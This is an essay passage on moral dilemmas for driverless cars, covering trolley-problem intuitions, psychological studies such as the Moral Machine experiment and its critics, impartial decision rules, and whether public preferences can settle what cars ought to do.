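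Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects to inferring what I may do from what I can decently do. If I would refuse to have my own toenail blackened to save five people, that is shabby of me. Yet if the only way to save them is to blacken yours, I should still do it. A president who dodged the draft as a young man may be in no position to lecture anybody about service, but whether he ought to introduce a draft depends on the reasons for and against it.

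Kamm similarly argues that we may impose some harms on others that we would not, and need not, accept ourselves. I may put a shield around the five even though the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else, and even if I would not use the shield when the trolley would bounce towards me. She also doubts that we can infer what is permissible with two options from what is permissible with three. If I can stop a murderer by shooting him in the leg, I must not kill him, but that doesn't show that I must not kill him when I have no other way to stop him.

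I find the toenail more persuasive than the shield, because the shield is another trolley case, and anyone who has begun to distrust intuitions about trolley cases will distrust this one too. Either way, the episode is awkward for those who think such intuitions are reliable, because the philosopher who did most to make the bystander case famous trusted her intuition about it for over twenty years before giving it up.

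Thomson's reversal matters less for cars than it might seem. In the same article, she describes a motorist whose brakes fail with five people ahead of him. He can steer right and kill one person, or left and kill himself. She argues that if he takes his hands off the wheel, he kills the five rather than merely letting them die. A driverless car heading for pedestrians is more like this motorist than like a bystander, so Thomson could allow it to swerve even after her reversal.

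### The trapdoor

Psychologists have meanwhile looked for the factors that actually move people's judgments. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) approached people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one version of Footbridge. The victim was a workman with a heavy backpack, and a bystander called Joe could make him fall in one of four ways:

- by pushing him with his hands (154 people);
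- by pushing him with a pole (72);
- by opening a trapdoor with a switch right next to him (160);
- by opening the trapdoor with a switch some distance away (82).

Participants rated the acceptability of Joe's action on a nine-point scale. Neither his distance from the victim nor whether he touched him made a significant difference. But people rated pushing the victim with a pole as significantly less acceptable than using the nearby switch. The important factor seems to be "personal force", meaning force that comes from the agent's own muscles. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, reports that 63 per cent approved of using the remote trapdoor. In his book *Moral Tribes*, Greene puts approval of the ordinary push at 31 per cent.

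People may have doubted that a push would work, so the researchers asked everyone how likely Joe's plan was to succeed in real life. People who expected it to go badly gave lower ratings, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

A further experiment with 366 people suggests that personal force matters only when Joe uses it on purpose. In one version he has to run across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off on the way. In another he has to push the man aside to get there. Only the deliberate push drew significantly lower ratings than the other versions. Greene and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed judgments of 19 other dilemmas, on a scale where 1 means forbidden and 4 permissible:

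| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

The left-hand column partly supports the optimists. Even without a push, people rated harm as a means lower than harm as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect predicts. The right-hand column is harder for them to explain, because no traditional principle makes it worse to use somebody by hand than by lever. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) imagines a friend who phones from the tracks to ask what he should do. We would hardly tell him that it depends on whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. Königs also finds it extremely hard to see how the trapdoor could make a moral difference.

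As Philosophical Disquisitions notes, the phone call may beg the question slightly, since somebody who thinks pushing is worse might well ask about that. A bigger limitation is that each participant saw only one version. If 31 per cent approve of the push and 63 per cent of the trapdoor, about a third of people would probably change their answer, but the rest could be consistent. Kamm is consistent. She gave the driver a button because some people had suggested that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong, and she judges the button just as wrong. She can therefore put the trapdoor in D* along with the push, but she has to set aside what most people think about the trapdoor while still relying on what they think about Switch.

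### Debunking arguments

Greene explains such results with his dual-process theory, which holds that we judge moral cases partly through quick emotional reactions and partly through slower reasoning. On this theory, pushing a man to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than turning a trolley. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that a better understanding of this psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of views on which an act's rightness depends on its consequences.

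Some of the early evidence for the theory turned out to be flawed. People who approved of harmful "personal" acts had seemed to take longer to answer, suggesting that they were overcoming a gut reaction. A reanalysis traced the effect to a few dilemmas in which the harm had no good purpose and nearly everyone quickly said no. Greene accepted the correction but kept the theory, for which he had other evidence, including brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage.

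Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we evolved a strong aversion to that kind of violence. Nobody had switches that killed at a distance, so we evolved no matching aversion to using them. Why Evolution Is True's *How should we be moral?* (2013) summarises the view Greene and Singer share, that our ancestors needed quick rules of thumb and that we no longer live in the surroundings for which those rules evolved.

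Both arguments have roughly this form:

1. People judge Footbridge as they do because of some factor F.
2. F is morally irrelevant.
3. So their judgment is not evidence that the push is wrong.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the argument depends mainly on its second premise, which no brain scan or experiment can establish. We have to rely on a moral intuition to judge that personal force is irrelevant. He also pointed out that evolution presumably shaped our concern for saving more lives too, so an appeal to origins alone would undermine consequentialism along with its rivals.

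Berker is right about the second premise, and Greene seems to agree, since he denies that an "ought" can be derived from psychology. But the first premise still needs evidence. Philosophers varied these cases for decades without identifying personal force as what influenced people's judgments. Once we know about that influence, we can ask whether we want to defend it.

Kamm's button challenges the first premise, because if toppling a man seems wrong even by remote control, muscle power can't be the whole explanation. She makes a similar point against Thomson, who had suggested that people accept the switch because it is a less drastic assault than a push. In Kamm's example, we could send a second trolley to knock the first one off course, but it would kill somebody on the way. We would only be turning a trolley, yet Kamm doubts that people would approve. Greene concedes that his theory is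 incomplete. For instance, it doesn't explain why people recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, which only requires pulling a trigger.

### Order, stakes and perspective

Less ambitious experiments may cast more doubt on these intuitions, because they test factors that nobody defends as morally relevant. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas in different orders to several hundred professional philosophers, and to comparison groups of other academics and non-academics. People who read about the push first tended to judge the switch more harshly. The philosophers' answers shifted about as much as everyone else's, and the order also affected whether they went on to endorse general principles such as the doctrine of double effect. In a follow-up three years later, order still affected philosophers who considered themselves experts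 on the issue, and making people stop and think did not reduce the effect.

Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared imagined choices with real ones in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants falsely believed that five mice were about to receive an electric shock unless they pressed a button that would send it to a single mouse instead. Those who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to leave the button alone as those who stood in front of the cages, and people's answers to written trolley cases did not predict what they did. This is a bigger problem for predicting behaviour than for ethics, because people can be right about what they ought to do even when they are wrong about what they would do.

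The most direct evidence about cars comes from *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019). Across seven studies, participants saw two pictures and chose whether a driverless car should kill its passengers or the pedestrians in front of it. They had no third option, which is common in such surveys. Some had to imagine being the passenger, others the pedestrian or an onlooker. Some had five seconds to answer, and others had much longer.

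In the first study, participants chose whether to kill one passenger or one pedestrian. In the hurried group, 21.5 per cent chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those with time to deliberate. The gap was far wider in a later study with two people in the car. Among participants who imagined being the pedestrian, 4 per cent of the hurried group and 60 per cent of the unhurried group chose to kill the pedestrian, although each of these groups had only a few dozen people.

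These online results probably exaggerate the effect of time. The survey software couldn't enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues dropped anyone in the hurried group who took longer than seven seconds and anyone in the other group who took less. This removed 198 of the 807 people in the first study, and it meant the study was partly comparing people who like to answer quickly with people who don't. The seventh study avoided this problem by using software that enforced the limits, and the researchers excluded nobody. In it, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each made 84 choices. Hurry reduced the odds of choosing to kill the pedestrians by 29 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the first study.

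The laboratory results also show the effect of perspective. The table gives the percentage of choices that killed the pedestrians:

| Participant imagines being | Hurried | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian | 32 | 43 |
| an onlooker | 39 | 50 |
| a passenger | 55 | 58 |

People answered differently depending on whether they imagined themselves as passengers or pedestrians. What a car ought to do in a given crash can't depend on that, so some of their answers must reflect something irrelevant. Extra time narrowed the gap between the two perspectives from 23 points to 15.

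The participants' clearest mistake was letting the passenger's seat affect their judgments. In the fifth study, the odds that they would kill the pedestrian to save the passenger were 2.2 times as high when the passenger sat in the back as when he sat in the front left seat. People apparently still held the person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible for the car, even though it drove itself and the picture showed no steering wheel.

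Some of the intuitions in the studies respond to factors that arguably matter. In the laboratory, people were more willing to sacrifice smaller groups and pedestrians who had crossed on red. But an earlier study had found the opposite about crossing on red, and the researchers suspect that participants thought the traffic light in the picture was the car's. An intuition can therefore respond to the right factor and still be wrong because of how the scene was drawn.

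### From trolleys to driverless cars

Königs concludes that we should distrust our intuitions about car dilemmas as well. Both trolley cases and car dilemmas ask us to sacrifice some people for others, so if our intuitions mislead us about trolley cases, they presumably mislead us about car dilemmas too. We normally give intuitions the benefit of the doubt, but Königs argues that anyone who wants to use these intuitions now has to show that they are reliable. He doesn't claim that they are always wrong.

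Königs accepts the many differences between tracks and roads as a reason not to carry verdicts from one to the other. Doubts about our intuitions can still carry over, because they only require that we make the same kind of judgment in both cases. The cases don't have to match in every relevant respect, as they would for a verdict to carry over.

A more serious difficulty is that the best-documented distortion in trolley cases is personal force, and nobody in a car dilemma pushes anyone. If personal force were the only thing distorting our intuitions, they might be more reliable about cars than about footbridges. The trapdoor result therefore supports the inference less than it first appears to. The findings about seats and perspectives support it better because they concern cars.

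Königs would have us start from general judgments instead of intuitions about cases. Some of his examples are hardly controversial, such as that killing more people is worse than killing fewer and that killing is worse than injuring. Others are more specific to traffic: it is more acceptable to kill somebody who crossed on red than somebody who did not, people in cars must not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, and a person taking part in traffic has a weaker claim to be spared than somebody sitting at a pavement café.

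Königs considers the objection that intuitions about trolley cases go wrong only because the cases leave out so much detail, and that our intuitions about fully described crashes might be sound. He replies that nobody has shown that simplicity is the cause, and that researchers will probably go on simplifying anyway. He adds that much of the missing detail concerns risk and other people's reactions, which people are notoriously bad at handling. That seems right about probabilities but is less convincing about responsibility, since telling people who ran the red light gives them a better chance of responding to something that matters.

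The other objection is that general judgments may just summarize our intuitions about cases. Perhaps we believe that hair colour is irrelevant only because it has seemed irrelevant in one case after another. If those intuitions are unreliable, so are the judgments based on them. Königs answers that trolley and car dilemmas can be only a tiny fraction of the cases behind our general judgments, and that we have no particular reason to doubt our intuitions about the rest. Besides, our general judgments about trolley cases conflict with our intuitions about them, which wouldn't happen if the judgments merely summarized those intuitions.

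This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that general judgments are reliable. The philosophers who saw the cases in a different order also changed their minds about the principles. General judgments also often conflict. Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian who is crossing legally or a concrete barrier, which would kill its two passengers. The number of lives favours the passengers, while the rule against shifting risks onto pedestrians favours the pedestrian. Königs accepts that applying such principles takes skill and judgment. But a judgment about which principle should win in a particular crash looks a lot like an intuition about a single case.

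### What happens to reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers use some version of what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with judgments at every level, from particular cases to abstract principles, give each some initial credibility, and adjust them until they fit together. Rawls described a method that one person can use alone, though some researchers now propose a collective version that draws on public opinion.

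Someone might believe that a driverless car should always do the least harm, but feel, when she reads about Keeling's skidding motorcyclist, that the car need not ram him to protect the crowd. She could qualify her principle, or keep it and decide that her feeling is mistaken. The method gives neither the principle nor the feeling automatic priority.

Königs wants people who think about driverless cars to depart from this model and ignore their intuitions about particular crashes, or at least discount them heavily. The reader's feeling about the motorcyclist would then give her little or no reason to change her principle. She could still change it if she believed, on more general grounds, that killing is worse than letting die.

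The departure from Rawls's method may be smaller than it sounds. Rawls counted only considered judgments, and he excluded those that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain from the answer. A five-second judgment by someone imagining herself being run over would be unlikely to qualify. Greene proposes a "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, which also takes into account scientific findings about where our judgments come from. We could then give no weight to an intuition about crashes that depends on which seat the passenger occupies, and some weight to one that persists through changes of order, perspective and time.

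On either approach, one half of Keeling's argument is better supported than the other. Nearly everyone condemns the surgeon in Transplant, and that verdict agrees with what we believe about consent and bodily integrity in ordinary medicine, beliefs we hold independently of trolley cases. The judgment that it is permissible to let the motorcyclist skid into the crowd has much less support. Anyone who wants to program a car to act on it would need to defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm without relying on intuitions about that one case.

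## What surveys about driverless-car dilemmas have found

Königs thinks designers should discount intuitions about particular crashes, but psychologists have kept collecting them, in far greater numbers than in the older trolley studies. A further problem is that people's answers in these surveys depend partly on which options the researchers give them, and the largest survey had only two.

### The Moral Machine

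In June 2016, an MIT-led research group opened a website called the Moral Machine. By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on it, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

Visitors saw two drawings side by side under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one pair, the car's brakes have suddenly failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors could also click a button to read a description of the victims. This survey design is called a forced choice because it offers only two outcomes, with no option to treat the people involved alike, for example by answering that age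 should make no difference.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, which the software drew from about 26 million possibilities. One was completely random. The other twelve came in pairs, each pair testing one of six factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or unfit people
- people of higher or lower social status, such as executives and homeless people

In every dilemma the software also randomly varied which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, bringing the total to nine factors. Age, gender, fitness and status are personal features of the victims, while the number of people and the choice between swerving and staying on course are structural features of the situation.

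Awad and colleagues left uncertainty out of their scenarios. Everyone in the car's path dies, and the car never mistakes a short adult for a child. They admit this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

### How to read the results

The researchers wanted to know how much each factor counted whatever else was in the picture. They measured this with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much a feature, such as being young, changes the probability that users spare somebody, averaged over all the other features in the survey. For age:

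$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{spare the young}) - P(\text{spare the old})$$

The result was 0.49, meaning that users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. The published article shows most of the other values only as bars on a chart, but Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) give them as numbers in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*. Users were 58 points more likely to spare humans than pets, and 51 points more likely to spare the larger group than the smaller one.

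We can convert these differences into percentages. When one group is young and the other old, users must spare one or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 therefore means that users spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old about 25.5 per cent. The right-hand column shows the results of the same calculation for all six factors.

| Users tended to spare | AMCE | Approximate share of choices (%) |
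|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 |
| more lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5 |
| the young over the old | 0.49 | 74.5 |
| higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5 |
| the fit over the unfit | 0.16 | 58 |
| women over men | 0.12 | 56 |

Respondents were also 35 percentage points more likely to spare pedestrians who crossed legally than those who did not, 10 points more likely to spare pedestrians than passengers, and 6 points more likely to spare a group when the car could do so by staying on course rather than swerving.

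An AMCE describes an average choice, so we can't infer from it how many people hold a preference. The 0.12 for gender could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards saving women, or that 12 per cent of users always saved the women while the other 88 per cent ignored gender and so saved women and men equally often. We would need to know which is closer to the truth to judge whether the public would accept cars that favour women.

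The researchers also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. Users were 15 points more likely to spare a girl than an ordinary adult, and the four characters they spared most were a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs, but more often than cats. Even so, few of them would probably vote for a car that runs over a criminal to save a dog.

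The users had heard of the site and chosen to visit it, rather than being sampled by the researchers. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women. The standard error for age is only 0.0008, but that figure covers only random error, and more visitors of the same kind would not make the sample more representative. It is somewhat reassuring that men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular users all leaned in the same directions. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the order of the effects hardly changed. However, the strength of several preferences differed between regions of the world, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat their data as the final word.

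### Adding a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the forced choice had produced some of these preferences, because somebody who thinks a car should ignore gender can't say so on the Moral Machine. They therefore ran three studies with a different kind of question.

In the first, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered eight questions about how to program driverless cars, one for each Moral Machine factor except pets. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. About half the participants faced a forced choice, for example between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

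Of those who had to choose, 87.7 per cent saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those with the third option chose equal treatment. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups are very unlikely to have held different views about women. Most people apparently would rather not use gender at all, but will use it to break a tie when they have to.

The 87.7 per cent is also much higher than the 56 per cent for gender in the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray regard their forced-choice results as a close match with the Moral Machine's, but the preferences match only in direction, not in size. The sizes probably differ because Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only gender, so even a slight preference decided the answer. A Moral Machine user who didn't care about gender could decide on other grounds, such as who was crossing on red.

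The third option was the only one that didn't mention killing, which might explain why people liked it. In their second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7).

The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. This isn't surprising, because crossing on red is something a person does, and it may have helped to cause the danger. Age and number also moved a good deal between the two studies, as the fuller figures in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair show:

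| | Forced choice, study 1 (%) | Third option, study 1 (%) | Reworded third option, study 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the young | 96.1 | 22.2 | 38.8 |
| Treat young and old equally | not offered | 77.3 | 61.1 |
| Save more lives | 99.6 | 60.0 | 81.6 |
| Treat both groups equally | not offered | 39.7 | 17.9 |

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two driverless cars to allow on the road. One used only structural features, such as the number of people, to make decisions, while the other also used personal features, including age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent of participants. But the choice grouped all the personal features together, so a participant who wanted cars to save children but was appalled by the idea of cars that save executives would probably have picked the first car too. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people think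 about using age alone.

Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

### The reply, and the sliders

The Moral Machine team replied in the same issue of Nature (2020). They accepted that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, and that users could not explicitly state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that users could still have acted on one, because every dilemma involved at least two factors. A user who thought cars should ignore age could have decided based on another factor. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

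This works better for age than for gender. The AMCE of 0.49 for age shows that many users responded to it, but the AMCE of 0.12 for gender could arise even if a large majority ignored gender, much as Bigman and Gray found.

The team also criticises the wording of the third option. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kind, but one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The second study moved the wording only partly towards this harsher description, but the change still lowered the share of people choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions.

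Awad and colleagues then present previously unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, users could go to a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user who thought age should not count could put the slider in the middle. Each slider started at a position the software had estimated from the user's choices. More than 99 per cent of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team answers from 585,531 users.

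On the sliders, the most common answers still favoured saving humans, more lives, younger people and those who crossed legally. The most common answer was neutral for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, where the AMCEs had been small. Only status showed a clear mismatch between the two sets of answers. Users had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they mostly wanted cars to treat everybody alike. The team thinks the dilemmas may have picked up an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on.

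Status and lawfulness have the same AMCE, 0.35, but when users could adjust the two preferences directly, they kept one and dropped the other. So we can't tell from an AMCE, even a fairly large one, whether people endorse a preference or would disown it.

The slider results may also be skewed because, as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest, users may not have wanted to contradict the choices they had just made. Somebody who had saved the child every time would find the age slider already set near the baby, and moving it to the middle would mean admitting that those choices were wrong. The team found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis using only the people who had moved each slider, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since a person can move a slider slightly and leave it close to where it started.

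There is now little dispute about gender, fitness or social status, because people mostly want cars to ignore these traits when given that option, whether by ticking a box or moving a slider. Saving more lives also has broad support and was the most popular answer in every version. The two teams still disagree about age. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore it, while most slider users apparently did not.

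### What "equally" might mean

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the word "equally". In the first study, 39.7 per cent of respondents who were offered the option wanted cars to treat larger and smaller groups equally, but the survey did not distinguish between two possible meanings of that answer. Some may have meant that each group should have the same chance of surviving, in which case the car would kill the larger group half the time. Others may have meant that every life counts the same, which most people would take as a reason to save the larger group.

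One way to treat people equally is to have the car choose at random. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even if it was not the group they favoured. Cars that killed at random outraged them less. A manufacturer could therefore follow the preference for saving children that most people express in forced-choice surveys and still cause a scandal if one of its cars deliberately killed a pensioner.

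In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) tested how willing people are to leave a choice to chance when one outcome is clearly worse. Students in a German laboratory did a tedious task and earned about €8.70 on average. They were then put into groups of four, and one student in each group had to decide who would lose their earnings. The decider could take the money from one person, take it from two others, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability.

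Of the 52 deciders whose decision was only hypothetical, 55.8 per cent took the money from one person and 34.6 per cent left it to chance. For the other 50, the losses were real, and the figures were 48 and 46 per cent. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that chance appeals more when the consequences are real, but only five more people chose it in the real case than in the hypothetical one (23 compared with 18).

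People could have chosen chance to avoid finding out whom they had harmed, so the researchers told the deciders in advance that they would learn the outcome either way. They also asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among the three possible decisions according to how moral each was. Half gave the most points to leaving it to chance, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to taking the money from a single person.

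In an online study of Americans, 389 participants read about an empty driverless car that must hit either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. Of these participants, 67.6 per cent wanted the car to kill the one and 30.6 per cent wanted it to choose at random. Another 372 people read about two patients and a single specialist who could save only one of them. One patient was 50 and had a 75 per cent chance of survival, while the other was 59 and had an 85 per cent chance. In this group, 51.1 per cent wanted the patient to be chosen at random.

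Together, these results suggest that many people see a random draw as a fair way to break a tie or near-tie, but most would not accept one if it meant an extra death on the road. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, found a similar tension. Slightly more of them preferred decisions that follow ethical rules, yet they rated random decisions as the most just.

### Impartiality and the rule that goes with it

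Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, think that earlier studies failed to separate impartiality from randomness. They argue that people like a random draw because it is impartial, meaning that the victims' personal features don't influence the choice. They take this idea of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who held that it only rules out certain reasons and doesn't determine what to do instead. A car also needs a decision rule, and an impartial designer could pick any of several.

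Imagine a driverless car whose brakes have failed. A woman is in the road ahead, and the car can avoid her only by swerving into a man at the side. Impartiality forbids the car to base its decision on who is a woman and who is a man. Here is what happens under three impartial rules, first in a single crash and then in ten crashes of exactly this kind:

| Rule | One crash | Ten crashes |
|---|---|---|
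| Inaction: stay on course | The woman dies | Ten women die |
| Chance: swerve with probability ½ | Each has a 50 per cent chance of dying | Five women and five men die on average |
| Alternation: do the opposite of last time | The woman dies if the car swerved last time, and the man if it did not | Five women and five men die |

The first row is impartial, though it may not look it. If the man were ahead and the woman at the side, the man would die under inaction, so the rule depends on where people are and not on their gender. But inaction doesn't give the two equal chances, and anyone who understands equality as equal chances will object that the woman dies merely because she was in the car's path. This is why Paulo and colleagues prefer the word "impartiality" to "equality".

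The rules sometimes have to be combined. In another of their cases, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or stay on course and kill both. A random draw among all three options could kill both, so the sensible impartial rule is to discard the option with the most deaths and choose between the other two at random.

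Paulo and colleagues surveyed 102 people online in November 2023 to find out which rules people accept. Participants considered choices between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each choice appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option each time. Unlike "treat equally", the third option now described what the car would do, and the wording for alternation was explicit that the car would kill.

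Participants picked the impartial option 68 per cent of the time overall. They picked it more often when it meant inaction (76 per cent) than when it meant chance (67) or alternation (61). The researchers find this understandable, since inaction involves no deliberate decision to kill anyone. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* similarly reports research by Meder and colleagues in which people generally preferred cars to stay in their lane, even if that did not minimise the expected loss. Staying in lane also has the practical advantage that the car doesn't need to work out what would happen if it swerved.

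In the Moral Machine, by contrast, staying on course had the smallest AMCE of the nine factors, at 0.06. The two findings are compatible, since people may give inaction little weight compared with saving children or reducing the number of deaths, but still find it a good way to decide once they have ruled out considering the victims' personal features.

The finding about inaction needs some caution, though, because no participant compared the three rules directly. Each question offered one rule and two partial options, so the study shows which rule people chose most often over partiality, not which they would choose if offered all three. The alternation option was also oddly worded. In the question about status, the car would alternate between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person, so it would have to identify which was which, whereas a car could alternate between staying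 on course and swerving without any information about either person. Some participants may have rejected alternation because, in this form, it wasn't really impartial.

The type of victim made a bigger difference than the rule. For gender, 90 per cent of participants chose the impartial option, and for status 74 per cent did, but for age only 41 per cent did, while the other 59 per cent wanted the car to save the child. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77 per cent had wanted cars to treat young and old alike, and 61 per cent did when this third option mentioned killing. Paulo and colleagues suspect that their result differs because they offered specific rules instead of a vague promise of equal treatment. Their small sample of 102 participants may also have contributed. But given the drop in Bigman and Gray's studies, at least some of the support for treating young and old alike seems to depend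 on not spelling out that a child may die.

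## From what most people judge to what cars ought to do

Suppose a survey had none of these problems: its sample was representative, its wording was neutral, and its participants could choose any rule they liked. If nine in ten of them wanted cars to save the child, we would know what the public thinks. Would it follow that cars ought to save the child?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality spend a while describing how things are and then suddenly begin to say what ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. If all the premises of an argument describe the world, we need at least one more, about what ought to be done, before we can draw a conclusion about what to do.

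Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate the gap with a deliberately bad argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The argument that cars should save more lives because most people want them to has the same gap, but it is harder to notice because most of us like the conclusion.

We could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Leaving out the preferences we disapprove of doesn't help either, because deciding which ones to leave out takes an ethical judgment that we can't get from the data. The designers of the Moral Machine made such a judgment, surely the right one, when they didn't ask whether cars should spare people of one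 race over another.

The Moral Machine team doesn't rely on such a sweeping premise. Awad and colleagues describe the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young as "building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics", and add that policymakers may not endorse them. One of the team, Iyad Rahwan, told Prospect that policymakers often have to protect basic rights even if the majority objects. The team wants experts to know where the public disagrees with them, so that they can prepare for resistance and explain themselves, but it doesn't want a referendum on crashes. It also suggests that experts who can't agree might use the public's preferences to break the tie, which would give survey results a small influence on the outcome.

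Giving public opinion even a small role in deciding how cars should behave requires a premise to justify it. The literature contains three main candidates: that wide agreement is evidence of what is right, that following public opinion makes a rule legitimate, and that surveys predict which rules people will accept.

### Agreement as evidence

1. Most people judge that cars should do X.
2. If most people judge that something is right, that is evidence that it is right.
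3. So there is evidence that cars should do X.

The second premise has some support from mathematics. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 10,001 people each have a 51 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues have suggested that something similar might happen in ethics, with one person's odd mistakes cancelling out another's.

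But if each person has a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. People's mistakes also have to be independent for a large majority to be reliable, and the known mistakes about car dilemmas aren't. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger to the back seat, their participants' answers shifted in one direction. If a drawing misleads most people in the same way, adding two million more visitors will only make us more confident in the wrong answer.

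In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to how computer scientists use such data. Researchers usually measure progress with a benchmark, which is a dataset with a way of scoring systems on it. This works well for photographs, because there is a fact about whether a picture shows a dog. Some researchers have treated the Moral Machine's data as a benchmark for ethics, so that a system scores well if it chooses what most visitors chose. According to LaCroix, this uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. A high score shows how closely the system agrees with an average of human opinion, but a manufacturer could advertise it as proof that its car is ethical.

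Studies of language models show how easily this happens. In *Large-scale Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Ahmad and Takemoto put the dilemmas to about fifty models and compared their preferences with those of the human visitors. Proprietary models and open models with more than ten billion parameters came fairly close. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models applied particular principles more rigidly than people do. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025) tested 19 models in over a hundred languages and found that their agreement with people varied considerably between languages. These models are now well out of date, but measuring alignment by closeness to human preferences is still a problem. Human visitors favoured people of higher status by 35 percentage points, so a model that ignored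 status would count as less "aligned" on that factor than one that preferred executives to the homeless.

LaCroix goes further and argues that moral dilemmas have no right answers by design. Philosophers vary a case until people's intuitions change, then try to explain the change. They can conclude only that if people have certain intuitions, this is why. On this view, using a dilemma to check whether a machine is ethical is a category mistake. The claim that dilemmas have no right answers seems too strong, since Foot and Thomson both thought that the surgeon may not cut up his patient, and their puzzle requires that to be true. The point about proxies doesn't depend on this stronger claim.

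Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that public opinion is then the best standard we can have. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers tend to present public opinion as more than that. He may be conceding too much. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still oppose slavery in a society that approves of it, and needn't think that majority opinion would settle the matter.

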